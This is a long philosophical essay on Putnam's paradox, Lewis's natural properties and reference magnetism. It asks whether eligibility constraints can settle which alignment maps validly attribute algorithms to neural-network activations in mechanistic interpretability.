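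Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument needs very little logic and doesn't depend on the theory being ideal. A copy of a model satisfies the same theory as the original, so the world only has to contain enough things to make a copy. If the argument works, every consistent theory is true unless it requires more things than there are. Putnam's 1988 argument about automata also relies on grouping things at will.

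### Newman's objection to Russell

Lewis acknowledges that the mathematician Max Newman had used almost the same argument against Bertrand Russell fifty years earlier. Russell held that we can learn from physics only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or relations are like. Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge amounts to hardly anything.

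Suppose we know only that some relation puts three unobserved events in order. Such a relation exists for any three things. For a teacup, the Moon and a sparrow, one such relation is the set of pairs (teacup, Moon), (Moon, sparrow) and (teacup, sparrow). So we know only that at least three things exist.

Russell could reply that the relation must be real, not an arbitrary list of pairs. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* recounts that Newman thought this defence would have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, which he considered much harder to justify. Russell's answer, in a letter of 24 April 1928, is usually read as a concession, but Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the printed text is missing a crucial "not".

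Lewis later adopted the kind of defence that Newman thought hard to justify. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes instead that we rank a construction lower if it depends on an earlier theory. This would count against the permuted interpretation of "Tom" and "cat", since we built it from the ordinary one. But this ranking doesn't explain what gave the words their ordinary interpretation.

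### Is every added constraint "just more theory"?

Many philosophers would say that causes settle what words refer to. On this view, "Tom" refers to Tom and not Rex because Tom is the source of our uses of the name. Putnam rejects this reply in both papers because the word "causes" also needs an interpretation. He thinks a causal theory of reference only adds more sentences to the total theory.

Suppose the small world also contains people's uses of the name "Tom", and the permutation leaves them in place. Tom causes these uses, so "Tom causes uses of the name 'Tom'" is true. On the permuted interpretation, "Tom" stands for Rex, and "causes" now pairs Rex with those uses. The sentence is still true, so accepting it doesn't help us choose between the interpretations.

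Lewis replies that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint C itself, and that making "C-theory" (the theory about the constraint) true isn't enough. If C requires reference to follow causes, a name's referent must actually cause uses of the name. Rex doesn't cause uses of "Tom", so the permuted interpretation violates C, even though it makes the sentence about causes true.

Lewis considers two reasons why someone might still feel that Putnam has a point. One is that the rules of debate favour the sceptic. Every answer uses words, so the sceptic can always ask how those words got their reference, and can't lose. But the answer may still be correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint it describes. Lewis credits this diagnosis to Michael Devitt, who had defended a causal constraint in the same way.

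The other reason is the belief that reference works as it does only because we decided that it should. If so, any constraint on reference would depend on a decision we'd have to express in words or thoughts, which would need interpreting too. Putnam's paper states this belief as "We interpret our languages or nothing does". Lewis thinks the belief leads straight to the paradox, and he rejects it. In his view, what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even how that is settled.

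Lewis also finds it odd that Putnam exempts from his argument philosophers who believe the mind can grasp things by a supernatural power. If "causes" is just another word that needs interpreting, "grasps" should be too. Lewis suspects that Putnam exempts these philosophers because they deny that we fix reference by our own decisions. But philosophers who rely on natural constraints can deny this too.

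Lewis's distinction between satisfying a description of a rule and obeying the rule seems right. An interpretation that permutes "causes" can satisfy the description without obeying the rule. But the distinction shows only that a constraint could fix reference without our stating it. Lewis is confident that one does, because he treats it as obvious that our words have fairly determinate referents.

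Putnam also accepts that "cat" refers to cats. He and Lewis disagree about whether explaining this requires anything beyond the use of a language. Putnam recommends a view he credits to Michael Dummett, that understanding a sentence is knowing how to verify it. On this view, people who know how to use "cat" don't also need to choose an interpretation, and "'cat' refers to cats" is trivially true. He says the problem of indeterminate reference arises only if we suppose that the use of a language could be fully settled while the language still lacked an interpretation.

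Lewis accepts that use may not settle what our words refer to, and looks for something else that does. He also thinks Putnam overstates how much of realism the argument would refute. Even if the argument succeeded, there would still be a world with parts, classes and relations, and many ways of interpreting our words as referring to them. Traditional opponents of realism said that we have too little of this, whereas Putnam objects that there are too many interpretations.

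### Natural properties as the missing constraint

Lewis thinks causes often matter to reference because our own descriptions mention them, as when someone thinks of a person as "the one I met yesterday". Those causes are then part of our theory, so Putnam's argument applies to them. For the missing constraint, Lewis instead prefers one that G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist, suggested in 1980 as a reply realists could give. It concerns the things referred to, not the speaker or the causal links between the speaker and those things.

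Lewis's answer builds on a distinction he drew in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) between two ideas of a property. In the broad sense, any class of things is a property, however miscellaneous. Lewis includes merely possible things, so the property of being a donkey is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. Properties in this sense don't tell us which things are alike. Three objects, such as Tom, Rex and the cup, form eight classes, including the empty one. Tom and Rex are together in two of them, and so are Rex and the cup. In a world like ours, any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or completely unlike.

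A small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Lewis leaves open what makes a property natural. On David Armstrong's theory of universals, things with a natural property literally have something in common. Naturalness could also be a basic fact about some classes, or be defined through a basic relation of resemblance. Lewis's reply to Putnam works with any of these accounts, as long as the difference between natural and other properties is objective.

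In the simplest version of Lewis's answer, a predicate may refer only to a class of things that share a natural property, which he calls an *eligible* class. Suppose that the natural properties in the small world are being a cat, being a dog and being asleep. The eligible classes are then {Tom}, {Rex} and {Tom, Rex}. The permuted interpretation fails because it makes "sleeps" apply to Rex and the cup. The false theory requires that everything, including the cup, is a cat or sleeps. No eligible class contains the cup, so the theory can no longer be made true, and whether a theory is true again depends on what the world is like.

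The same example shows that eligibility has to apply to the whole interpretation. Under the permutation, "cat" applies to dogs such as Rex, and the class of dogs is as natural as the class of cats. But other words get less natural meanings. "Purrs" has to apply to dogs paired with purring cats, and "is bigger than" has to compare the sizes of the animals' partners. Lewis therefore prefers the interpretation with the greatest overall eligibility, other things being equal.

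Names need a similar constraint. Lewis compares the cat Bruce with a cat-shaped region of air, dust and other matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is a much more eligible referent because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his boundary but not at the region's.

### How natural is a cat?

A strict division into eligible and ineligible classes is too crude for real languages. Lewis thinks the perfectly natural properties are probably those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. If words could refer only to these, "cat" would have no meaning. But if words could refer to anything with a finite definition in terms of these properties, far too many strange classes would qualify.

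Naturalness therefore comes in degrees. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects it to the perfectly natural ones. The chains that connect cats, pencils and puddles to physics are long, but those for miscellaneous classes are much longer. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, explicitly measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition.

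Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows that the length of a definition depends on which words it starts from. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before the year 2000, or blue and not examined before then. If "green" and "blue" are the basic words, grue needs a longer definition than green. But suppose the basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen is defined like grue with the colours swapped. Then a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2000, or bleen and not examined before then, so green needs the longer definition. Lewis avoids this tie by requiring all definitions to start from the perfectly natural properties, whatever words people use.

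Lewis allows unnatural referents. "Grue" has a meaning, so people can refer to grue things if they make the effort. The correct interpretations strike the best balance between choosing eligible referents and making the speakers' theory come out true.

Suppose a community applies "fish" to trout, salmon and whales. Interpreting the word as "fish or whales" makes their sentence "whales are fish" true, but that class is less natural than the class of fish, which would make the sentence false. If whales come up only occasionally, the best interpretation may be that they mean fish and are mistaken about whales, but the broader class may fit better if they regularly treat whales as central examples. Lewis admits that it is vague how much truth should count against eligibility, so some indeterminacy will remain. He thinks a sensible realist can accept this because it is much less severe than the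 indeterminacy Putnam argued for.

### The same problem in thought

Lewis regarded starting with language as a simplification, because what people mean depends partly on what they believe and want. In the last part of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he argues that thought is open to the same kind of reinterpretation as language, so a theory of thought might not settle the meanings of words either.

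*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz, 2006) gives an example that helps to show why. Mary orders mushroom soup. She could want ordinary soup or soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. Two possible worlds could differ only in this respect, so that Mary has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both.

Suppose that, on the ordinary interpretation, Mary gives the first world a probability of 0.99 and a value of 10, and the kangaroo world a probability of 0.01 and a value of −5. The expected value of ordering is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5) = 9.85. If we swap the probabilities and values between the worlds, Mary is almost sure that the soup will turn into a kangaroo, and wants it to. The expected value is still 9.85, so this interpretation predicts the same order. Because the two worlds contain the same evidence, nothing Mary sees later will distinguish them.

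Lewis concludes that, in addition to principles about how beliefs and desires lead to action, we need principles about what people are likely to believe and want. These additional principles favour natural content, so other things being equal, we should interpret people as believing that emeralds are green rather than grue.

Lewis applies this to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. *Quaddition* gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 if either number is above some very high limit. A person who has never worked with numbers above the limit has done nothing that rules out quaddition. Lewis answers that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, while someone who quadds does something different. Quaddition needs an extra "or" in its definition, which makes it less natural than addition and less eligible as something to intend.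 A person could still decide to quadd, but it would take a special effort.

### Could our words refer to numbers?

Williams (2007) argues in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that length of definition doesn't exclude all the bad interpretations. It works reasonably well against permutations, because we usually define a permuted property by defining the original and then adding the permutation, which normally makes the definition longer. But Drobňák (2022) explains in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* that Williams's rival interpretation comes from a construction by the logician Leon Henkin, which makes our words refer to numbers and isn't a permutation of the intended interpretation.

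A simplified version of the construction goes as follows.

1. Add an endless supply of new names, c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, to the language of our total theory. Whenever the theory implies that something of a certain kind exists, let one of the new names stand for an example.
2. Go through all the sentences in order, adding each one to the theory if it is consistent with what is already there, and adding its negation if it isn't. The result settles every question.
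3. Let the objects be the numbers of the new names, and let "cat" apply to the number n if "cₙ is a cat" is in the completed theory. (If the theory implies that two names stand for the same thing, use the smaller number for both.)

If our total theory is consistent, it is now true of numbers. Since sentences can be coded as numbers, we can write the whole recipe as a definition in arithmetic. The definition has to include the theory's axioms but is otherwise the same for every predicate, and its length doesn't depend on how complicated cats are.

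The definition of a cat in terms of mass, charge and other basic physical properties would be enormous. If it is longer than the arithmetical definition, numbers are more eligible by Lewis's measure. They may also fit our theory better, because they make all of it true, including its mistakes. Williams calls worlds where this happens *Pythagorean worlds*. Such worlds could resemble ours, except that their inhabitants refer to numbers when they seem to be talking about cats. It would be absurd if what we mean by "cat" depended on whether physics is simple enough to prevent this.

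The objection assumes that arithmetical terms are natural enough to give short definitions. It would be strange to deny this by counting numbers among the miscellaneous classes, since mathematics is useful in describing almost everything. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) considers three ways of changing the measure instead. The first is to count some large-scale properties as natural in themselves, so that "cat" no longer needs a definition in terms of physics. The second is to treat comparisons of naturalness as basic and stop tying them to length of definition. The third is to tie eligibility to a more parochial standard, which makes it easy to favour the ordinary interpretation but gives up some of the objectivity that Lewis wanted.

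Schwarz replies more directly that the way we use words rules out interpreting them as referring to numbers, without any appeal to naturalness. People say "it's raining" when they see rain, and they expect others to do the same. An interpretation in arithmetic doesn't account for these facts. This is a good reply for a theory that includes facts about use, but in "Putnam's Paradox" the only constraint besides eligibility is that our total theory must be true.

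### Did Lewis believe it?

Schwarz uses this gap to argue that the paper doesn't present Lewis's own view of language. Elsewhere, Lewis explains meaning through conventions. Speakers of English try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and everyone knows this, so the sentence is evidence of rain. These conventions apply to whole sentences, and word meanings are only devices for working out when each sentence is true. If two assignments of word meanings give the same results for every sentence, Lewis sees no further fact about which is correct, so the permuted interpretation of "Tom" and "cat" isn't a problem for this account.

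Schwarz finds only small roles for naturalness in this theory. In a 1992 paper, Lewis uses it to give meanings to sentences too long for anyone to use, by extending the rules for shorter sentences in the most natural way. Naturalness also helps to exclude strange beliefs and desires, as in Mary's case. Schwarz suspects that even this role is unnecessary. Most people don't want soup that turns into a kangaroo, and we could include that in our account of what people are like. We also couldn't infer from a general rule in favour of natural properties that Mary wants soup instead of a saucer of mud, because mud is just as natural.

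Lewis's text gives this reading some support. He warns at the start of "Putnam's Paradox" that he accepts Putnam's focus on language only for the sake of argument and would rather begin with thought. The theory he repairs there, on which all words get their meanings from the total theory that contains them, also has obvious defects. A community whose only sentences were "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining" could use them perfectly well, even though no theory in that language would define the words.

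In *Against Magnetism* (2013), Schwarz went further, claiming there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed *reference magnetism*, the view that natural properties attract the meanings of words. Lewis's letters have since made this claim harder to defend. In several written between 1983 and 2001, he said he accepted either reference magnetism or the view that total theory fixes meaning, or both.

One way to reconcile the letters with Lewis's other work is to let conventions decide when sentences are true, and use naturalness only to choose between word meanings that give the same results. Schwarz objects in *Lewis on magnetism* that this view has little point, because Putnam concluded that our total theory can't be false, and a rule for choosing between interpretations that agree on every sentence wouldn't block that conclusion. Brian Weatherson takes a middle position in *The Role of Naturalness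 in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. On his reading, naturalness matters to meaning only because it matters to what it is rational to believe and want, and the usual account of Lewis is a useful rule of thumb.

Answering the historical question wouldn't show whether eligibility solves Putnam's problem. But on Schwarz's reading, use and ordinary psychology exclude most bad interpretations, so naturalness only has to rule out those that fit everything people do and perceive, such as grue, quaddition and Mary's kangaroo.

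### Why should fundamental physics decide what we mean?

Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that a physicalist should take physics at face value, including physicists' claim to discover which properties are elite, or perfectly natural.

But physics may not provide a single list. *Realism and Reason* describes a world that consists of a straight line. One account of the line includes both points and segments, while another includes only segments and treats "point" as shorthand for a set of ever smaller segments. Putnam thinks that both accounts are correct and that real physics has many similar cases, such as theories that treat fields as objects and theories that use only particles acting at a distance. If so, a property might have a short definition in one correct account and a long one in another. Lewis would have to insist that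 only one account describes the line as it really is, or show that the choice of account makes little difference to which properties are more natural.

The objection also applies to ordinary meaning. People talked about sticks, stones and cats for thousands of years without knowing about quarks. Schwarz doubts that our everyday understanding of other people implies that physics ultimately settles what they believe and want. Chalmers finds reference magnetism interesting but sees little reason to accept its most radical versions, in which facts about the world determine what we think about largely independently of our minds.

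Lewis argues mainly by elimination that reference is fairly determinate, that our own decisions can't explain this, and that eligibility could. In a 2005 draft of the paper on eligibility, Williams offers a better motivation for the proposal, though the paper goes on to criticise it. An assignment of meanings is a kind of theory about a group of speakers, and we judge theories by their simplicity as well as their fit with the data. How simple a theory is depends on the vocabulary used to state it, and Lewis had already used natural properties to choose the vocabulary when comparing proposed laws of nature. If the same standard applies to theories of meaning, eligibility is part of how we judge theories in general rather than a special rule for answering Putnam.

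Lewis also needs to explain what fixes the meanings of logical words such as "every", "some" and "not", which he takes as given for simplicity. "Every" could be reinterpreted to mean "every one of the things on some list", just as "cat" could be reinterpreted. *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* examines whether some candidate meanings of logical words are also more natural than others, which Lewis's examples of mass, charge and green things don't address.

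In 2018 the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta challenged the value of naturalness. Imagine people who prefer classifications like "grue" and "bleen", and who have their own counterparts of naturalness and of what makes a theory worth having. Each group's science misses what matters by the other's standards, so a believer in natural properties has to explain why our standards are objectively better than theirs. One reply is that rival concepts don't make facts less objective, because the facts we state in our terms hold even if other people prefer different terms. But those people would presumably have a counterpart of reference too, on which "cat" stands for whatever best fits their standards. Lewis can say that this relation isn't reference, and he may be right, but he would need a further argument to show why reference is the relation worth caring about.

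## Does Lewis's reply carry over from words to activations?

Putnam showed that almost any consistent theory is true under some interpretation, and the theorem about alignment maps shows that almost any algorithm fits almost any network under some map. Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that some referents are more eligible than others. The corresponding answer for networks would be that some parts of the activations are better suited than others to serve as variables. Although the two problems are closely parallel, Lewis's way of measuring eligibility does not carry over to networks.

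Published work draws only part of this parallel. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments about rocks and walls. They mention a "metaphysically weighty" notion of naturalness as one possible remedy, but don't discuss Lewis. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* (2024) derives the result about rocks from push-through, a technique in model theory that also produces Putnam's pairing of numbers with cats and cups. The item-by-item comparison below, including the match between eligibility and restrictions on maps, is a reconstruction that goes beyond both papers.

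### Matching the two problems item by item

| Putnam and Lewis | Role claims | Match |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretation | An alignment map, with its translation into values | Exact in form |
| A predicate, such as "cat" | One value of a variable, such as "the first pair is equal" | Close |
| The things a predicate applies to | The network states that count as having that value | Close |
| Words for observable things | Inputs and outputs | Close |
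| The total theory | The algorithm, including what it predicts under interventions | Loose |
| Eligibility | A restriction on the class of maps | Loose |

Interpretations and maps match in form because in both, every assignment can change at once while the overall pattern stays the same. Permuting the referents of words leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged. Geiger and colleagues give a parallel result for causal models, that any invertible re-description of a model's variables produces a second model. Each intervention on the second model corresponds to some operation on the first with matching effects.

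A predicate corresponds to one value of a variable, not to the whole variable. In the hand-built equality network, "the first pair is equal" applies to the states in which a₁ and a₂ are both zero, much as "cat" applies to Tom.

Inputs and outputs resemble Putnam's words for observable things, which keep their ordinary meaning while words like "electron" change theirs. An algorithm that solves the task resembles a theory that predicts every observation. Researchers have already settled what the inputs and outputs stand for, and Curtis-Trudel's example of a simple circuit shows why this matters. The circuit outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts stands for 0, but "or" if the assignment is reversed. The two voltages are equally natural, so eligibility could not settle which function the circuit computes.

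The analogy between the total theory and the algorithm is weaker because the theorem about networks makes more assumptions. Putnam's argument requires only that the world contain enough things. Curtis-Trudel notes that the argument about rocks also depends on how many states a rock has, not on how those states interact. The theorem about networks applies only if the network solves the task, gives different inputs different activations and is large enough for the algorithm. So even a role claim that allows every map implies something about the network, though mostly about its behaviour and size.

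Eligibility differs from restrictions on maps in two ways. First, eligibility comes in degrees and is weighed against truth, whereas a restriction either allows a map or rules it out. Description length is more like eligibility in this respect. Second, Lewis's theory is about the *content* of a representation, which is what it represents, but an alignment map first has to find its *vehicle*, which is the part of the network that carries it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between vehicle and content.

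Something like Lewis's trade-off does arise for content. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost follows the three-step equality algorithm. One pair of unequal objects puts it into the state it normally enters for equal ones, and it gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair as equal. But another algorithm, with a variable for "equal, or this particular pair", fits the network perfectly, and on that description the network doesn't misrepresent the pair. To say that it does, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Lewis might similarly say that a community means "fish" by its word and is wrong about whales.

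### Interventions can be reinterpreted too

An interpretation only has to make a theory's sentences true, but a claim about the role that part of a network plays also has to predict the effects of interventions correctly. Researchers therefore seem to have a test that Putnam's opponents lacked, because they can override part of the network and observe the output, which no reinterpretation of words will change.

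The difficulty is that the map also determines which operation counts as intervening on the variable. Geiger and colleagues make this explicit by using one function to translate network states into algorithm states, and another to translate operations on the network into interventions on the algorithm. A researcher who chooses an invertible alignment map also fixes the second function.

The relabelled equality circuit shows how much this can hide. Its map turns the circuit's own variables, D₁ and D₂, into B₁ for the first pair and B₂ for the second. How a researcher must change the circuit to "set B₁ to 0" depends on what has already happened to B₂.

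| Earlier intervention | New rule for D₁ | New rule for D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always 0 | 1 exactly when the last two inputs differ |
| B₂ held at 1 | Always 0 | Always 0 |
| B₂ held at 0 | Always 0 | Always 1 |

The map treats these three different operations on the circuit as the same intervention. Geiger and colleagues require the operations to form an *intervention algebra*, which roughly means that they combine as ordinary interventions do. For example, setting B₁ and then B₂ must have the same result as setting them in the opposite order. But every invertible map meets this requirement, so it doesn't exclude any of the contrived ones.

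A contrived map thus reinterprets "intervention on the variable", much as Putnam reinterpreted "causes". Applied here, Lewis's reply to Putnam would be that B₁ must respond to a real intervention on B₁, not just to whatever counts as one under the map.

But whether an operation intervenes on a single variable depends on what the variables are. If we start from D₁ and D₂, setting B₁ to 0 looks like a compound operation, because it changes both of their rules. If we start from B₁ and B₂, setting D₁ to 0 looks compound, because it fixes B₁ at 0 and makes B₂ depend on all four inputs instead of the last two. Goodman's "green" and "grue" have the same symmetry. We can choose between the two descriptions by saying that D₁ and D₂ are the circuit's real variables, but that is a claim about eligibility.

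One could instead allow only values that actually occur, as interchange interventions do, but this restriction has to apply to the network's own activations. A researcher who uses a contrived map applies it to the new description, which doesn't rule out activations that no input produces. In the proof of the theorem, for example, each coordinate of the mixture (7, 13, 13) occurs in ordinary runs, but the map may still convert the mixture into such activations.

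Pruss (2019) gives an example with two electronic devices. Device A adds two eight-digit binary numbers that the user enters on two rows of switches. Device B has a third row, and an input is valid only if the user has entered the sum there. Each valid input of A then corresponds to a valid input of B with the same output, so by this standard B is an adder too, though it wouldn't be without the restriction on inputs. The user of B has to work out the sum, much as the map in the relabelled circuit has to carry out a step of the algorithm.

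Interventions are still useful because the researcher doesn't control the result once the map is fixed. A map can then fail, as the wrong grouping of units did in the hand-built network. Putnam runs no comparable risk when he reinterprets "causes". Interventions therefore test a map severely if it comes from a restricted class, but they can't justify the restriction by themselves.

### What would be natural inside a network?

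Lewis left it to physicists to discover the perfectly natural properties, and nobody could write out the definition of a cat in terms of them. Researchers studying a neural network are much better placed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will. With a complete description of the lowest level, researchers might be able to apply Lewis's measure and see which properties have the shortest definitions.

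A complete description does not identify the variables, though. *Causal Abstraction* notes that looking at the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality gives no insight into whether the network implements the three-step algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers have to posit the variables and then test for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. We could still use Lewis's measure to rank the proposals, but the ranking would depend on which properties of the network we treat as basic.

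Taken literally, Lewis's measure starts from physics, so it favours the states of the computer's chips. A computer usually stores an activation as a row of bits, with one bit for the sign and the rest for the size. "Neuron 37 is negative" then depends on a single memory cell, but so does "the last bit of neuron 37 is 1", which is usually little more than rounding error. A direction in a layer of 512 neurons depends on thousands of cells and a rule for weighting and adding their contents. The measure would therefore rank a rounding bit far above a direction that the network uses. It could also give different rankings for two copies of the same network on different chips.

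Even the grouping of voltages into bits doesn't follow from physics alone. Curtis-Trudel explains that engineers design modern digital circuits to have two stable states, one near 0 volts and another at around 2 or 3 volts. That makes the grouping sensible, but electromagnetic theory doesn't require it.

We could leave out the hardware and treat the activations as basic. A neuron then has a shorter definition than most other directions. Favoring neurons in this way makes sense for the hidden units of feedforward layers but is arbitrary in the residual stream.

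If all directions are equally basic, rotating the residual stream no longer changes the ranking, but the ranking also no longer helps us choose between directions. The parasite features found with linear maps would be as eligible as the variables a model really uses.

The regions that activations occupy can have sharp boundaries, like the one that made the cat Bruce an eligible referent. Llama's separate states for the seven weekdays are an example. Geiger and colleagues mention the philosopher Nicholas Shea's related suggestion that representational vehicles could be sets of points in a network's state space.

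Of the four candidates, occupied regions come closest to Lewis's idea that natural properties mark real similarities. They also exclude the patched states that no input produces. But which regions are occupied depends on the inputs, so a model that reads only English text may leave some regions empty that text in other languages would fill. Lewis's properties don't depend on which examples happen to exist, because they include merely possible things. A parasite feature can also stay within occupied regions for some swaps, as it did when it turned "the man" into a state for "the women".

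So Lewis's own measure favours the least useful candidate, and the more useful ones require a different starting point. Definition from physics fails here because what a network does with its activations depends very little on what its chips are made of. It seemed unsuitable for cats for much the same reason.

Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single right starting point. They criticise researchers who speak of carving networks "at their joints" for assuming without argument that each network has one natural decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no one level is privileged as the one that contains the real mechanism. Lewis allowed for degrees of naturalness, so he could accept natural properties at several levels, but he still needed a common base from which to measure those degrees.

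### Which states may realise the same role?

A more modest approach is to leave physics aside and ask which states of a single system are similar enough to count as the same functional state. *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism*, a 2009 article that Peter Godfrey-Smith describes in *Online Papers*, leads to this question. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. The article examines arguments that a description of such roles either applies trivially to any complex system or adds nothing to a description of the system's behaviour.

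Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* retells, as its main example, a story in which a bucket of water works as a vending machine. A Coke costs 15 cents and the machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, so it needs three states, one each for holding 0, 5 and 10 cents. Each coin that falls into the bucket makes ripples slightly different from any others. A designer with enormous knowledge of the water could build a detector that recognises each pattern and releases a Coke, with or without change, whenever a real machine would.

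One 10-cent coin leaves the water in one state and two 5-cent coins leave it in another. Both have to count as "holding 10 cents", though nothing about the water makes them alike. The detector does the same job as the look-up table in the proof about networks. It works only if different sequences of coins produce different ripples, just as the proof requires different inputs to produce different activations.

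Godfrey-Smith concludes that there must be some limit on which total physical states we may group together as one functional state. Curtis-Trudel classifies this as a naturalness constraint. It is more useful for alignment maps than definition from physics, because applying it means comparing a network's states with each other. The states that count as "equal" in the hand-built network are alike in two of their units, while those in the look-up table may have nothing in common except their entry.

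The constraint is a problem for functionalists, who, as Godfrey-Smith points out, often wanted weak criteria so that physically unlike systems could share a mental state. This raises the question of whether such a shared state is a natural kind. Philosophers ask the same about kinds in the special sciences (those other than fundamental physics, such as biology and psychology). Lawrence Shapiro poses a dilemma, which *functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) sets out and disputes. If two realisers differ in the properties that matter to what they cause, he argues, they belong to different kinds, and if they don't, they aren't really different realisations.

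The dilemma suggests a way to compare encodings in networks. Suppose two networks store "the first pair is equal" along different directions, and the later weights in each compensate for the difference. The directions then don't affect what the variable does, so we can count both as the same encoding. But the small recurrent networks that store symbols in an onion representation have to retrieve them in a fixed order, while the large ones give each position its own subspace. By Shapiro's standard the two encodings may be different kinds, although both store "the second symbol is a".

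Schiller proposes that two physical states are similar enough to realise the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system behaves afterwards, and without adjusting how we read its inputs and outputs. The bucket of water fails this test because water in a different state would ripple differently at the next coin, and the designer would have to rebuild the detector. Schiller offers the test as a way to spell out a naturalness constraint that Chalmers mentioned but left open. It applies only within one system or between very similar ones, since a part from a silicon computer wouldn't work in one made of tin cans and string.

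This test is too easy to pass for a network that reads one input, gives an answer and stops. The absurd algorithm that answers questions by counting letters has two variables: whether the number of letters is even, and whether that result agrees with the correct answer. Two questions with the same values for both variables also have the same answer. Swapping the states of a whole layer between them therefore leaves the network's answer unchanged, and the contrived map passes. The test may be more demanding for a network that keeps receiving new inputs, because later behaviour could reveal differences between the swapped states.

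### Does explanation need more than control?

Geiger and colleagues doubt that interventions can justify a naturalness constraint. They rely on an *interventionist* account of explanation, in which we explain something by finding what makes a difference to it. With a good explanation, we can work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, how to control the outcome.

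By this standard, a contrived map has no defect. It guarantees perfect control of the network for every what-if question the algorithm can answer, and the operations it provides combine as ordinary interventions do. Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the proof of the theorem as a recipe for building such controls, though it may not be feasible in practice. They compare the theorem to results that researchers usually present as encouraging, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Those results don't restrict the map between model and system either.

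Anyone who wants to exclude contrived maps therefore has to appeal to something else, such as naturalness or an independent account of what the network's states represent. Such an account would rule out some maps because they operate on meaningless combinations of states. Geiger and colleagues instead accept a minimal notion of implementation that allows every map. They argue that many true claims about implementation explain very little because they don't help us predict what a network will do in new situations.

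A follower of Lewis could object that naturalness is already part of causal explanation. On Lewis's view, natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause, so an account of causes that ignores them is incomplete. Interventionists can reply that they only need to know what would happen under each operation, and that the network's weights already determine this.

But someone has to choose the variables before applying the interventionist account. Geiger and colleagues say that turning an ordinary computational model into a causal one requires "some way to carve the model into natural causal variables". They also say that a precise claim about what a physical object computes must start from a suitable mathematical model of that object. For a neural network, researchers nearly always start from its units and weights rather than voltages or the coordinates of a contrived map.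 So they treat some variables as more natural than others before they consider which alignment maps to allow.

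## Are the constraints principled or conventional?

Researchers who test whether a network implements an algorithm have already decided which maps to allow. The constraint is principled if something about the network makes this decision right or wrong. Otherwise it is a convention, like measuring temperature in Celsius, and another researcher could choose differently without making a mistake. But "principled" has several meanings, and a constraint can satisfy some without satisfying others.

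### Four meanings of "principled"

In the weakest sense, a constraint is principled if the researcher fixes it before testing the claim. A researcher who tries rotations, gets a low score and then tries larger and larger RevNets until a favoured algorithm fits has in effect allowed every map. Fixing the class in advance prevents this, but the chosen class may be a bad one. Sutter and colleagues defined a narrow class of linear maps and still found a carry variable that Llama doesn't seem to use.

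A stricter demand is that the constraint not depend on arbitrary notation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls a function invariant under a transformation if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged. The absolute value |z|, for example, is invariant under replacing z with −z. An invertible linear change to a network's activations also leaves the output unchanged if no non-linearity follows and the next layer's weights compensate. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) bases its definition of interpretability on symmetries. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain that if two internal descriptions differ only by such a transformation and produce the same behaviour, any difference between the explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of description.

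Joshi and colleagues object that it is unclear how breaking a symmetry makes an actual method fail. Rotations provide an example. Earlier, two units stored p and q as p + q and q, and no rotation could change p without disturbing q. A second network could store p and q in separate units and compute exactly the same function with different weights in the next layer. A search over rotations would find p in the second network but not in the first. The class of all invertible linear maps gives the same result for both, but it also makes parasite features easier to find. A constraint can therefore become less dependent on notation and less reliable at the same time. (In a transformer's residual stream there is some reason to stop at rotations, because layer normalisation rescales the state by roughly its length, which rotations preserve and most other linear maps don't.)

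One can also require the class of maps to match what the network's own parts can use, or the maps to help predict behaviour not yet observed. A class of maps can pass some of these tests and fail others. Groups of residual-stream coordinates, for example, are easy to fix in advance, but they give different results in a rotated copy of the model, and the next weight matrix can read any other direction just as well.

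### Does a network have its own divisions?

A realist about maps holds that some maps follow divisions that exist in the network whether or not anyone interprets it. Agreement under interventions alone can't reveal these divisions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact match between two models leaves open where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. An invertible re-description preserves the match, so the match is no reason to prefer one description over another.

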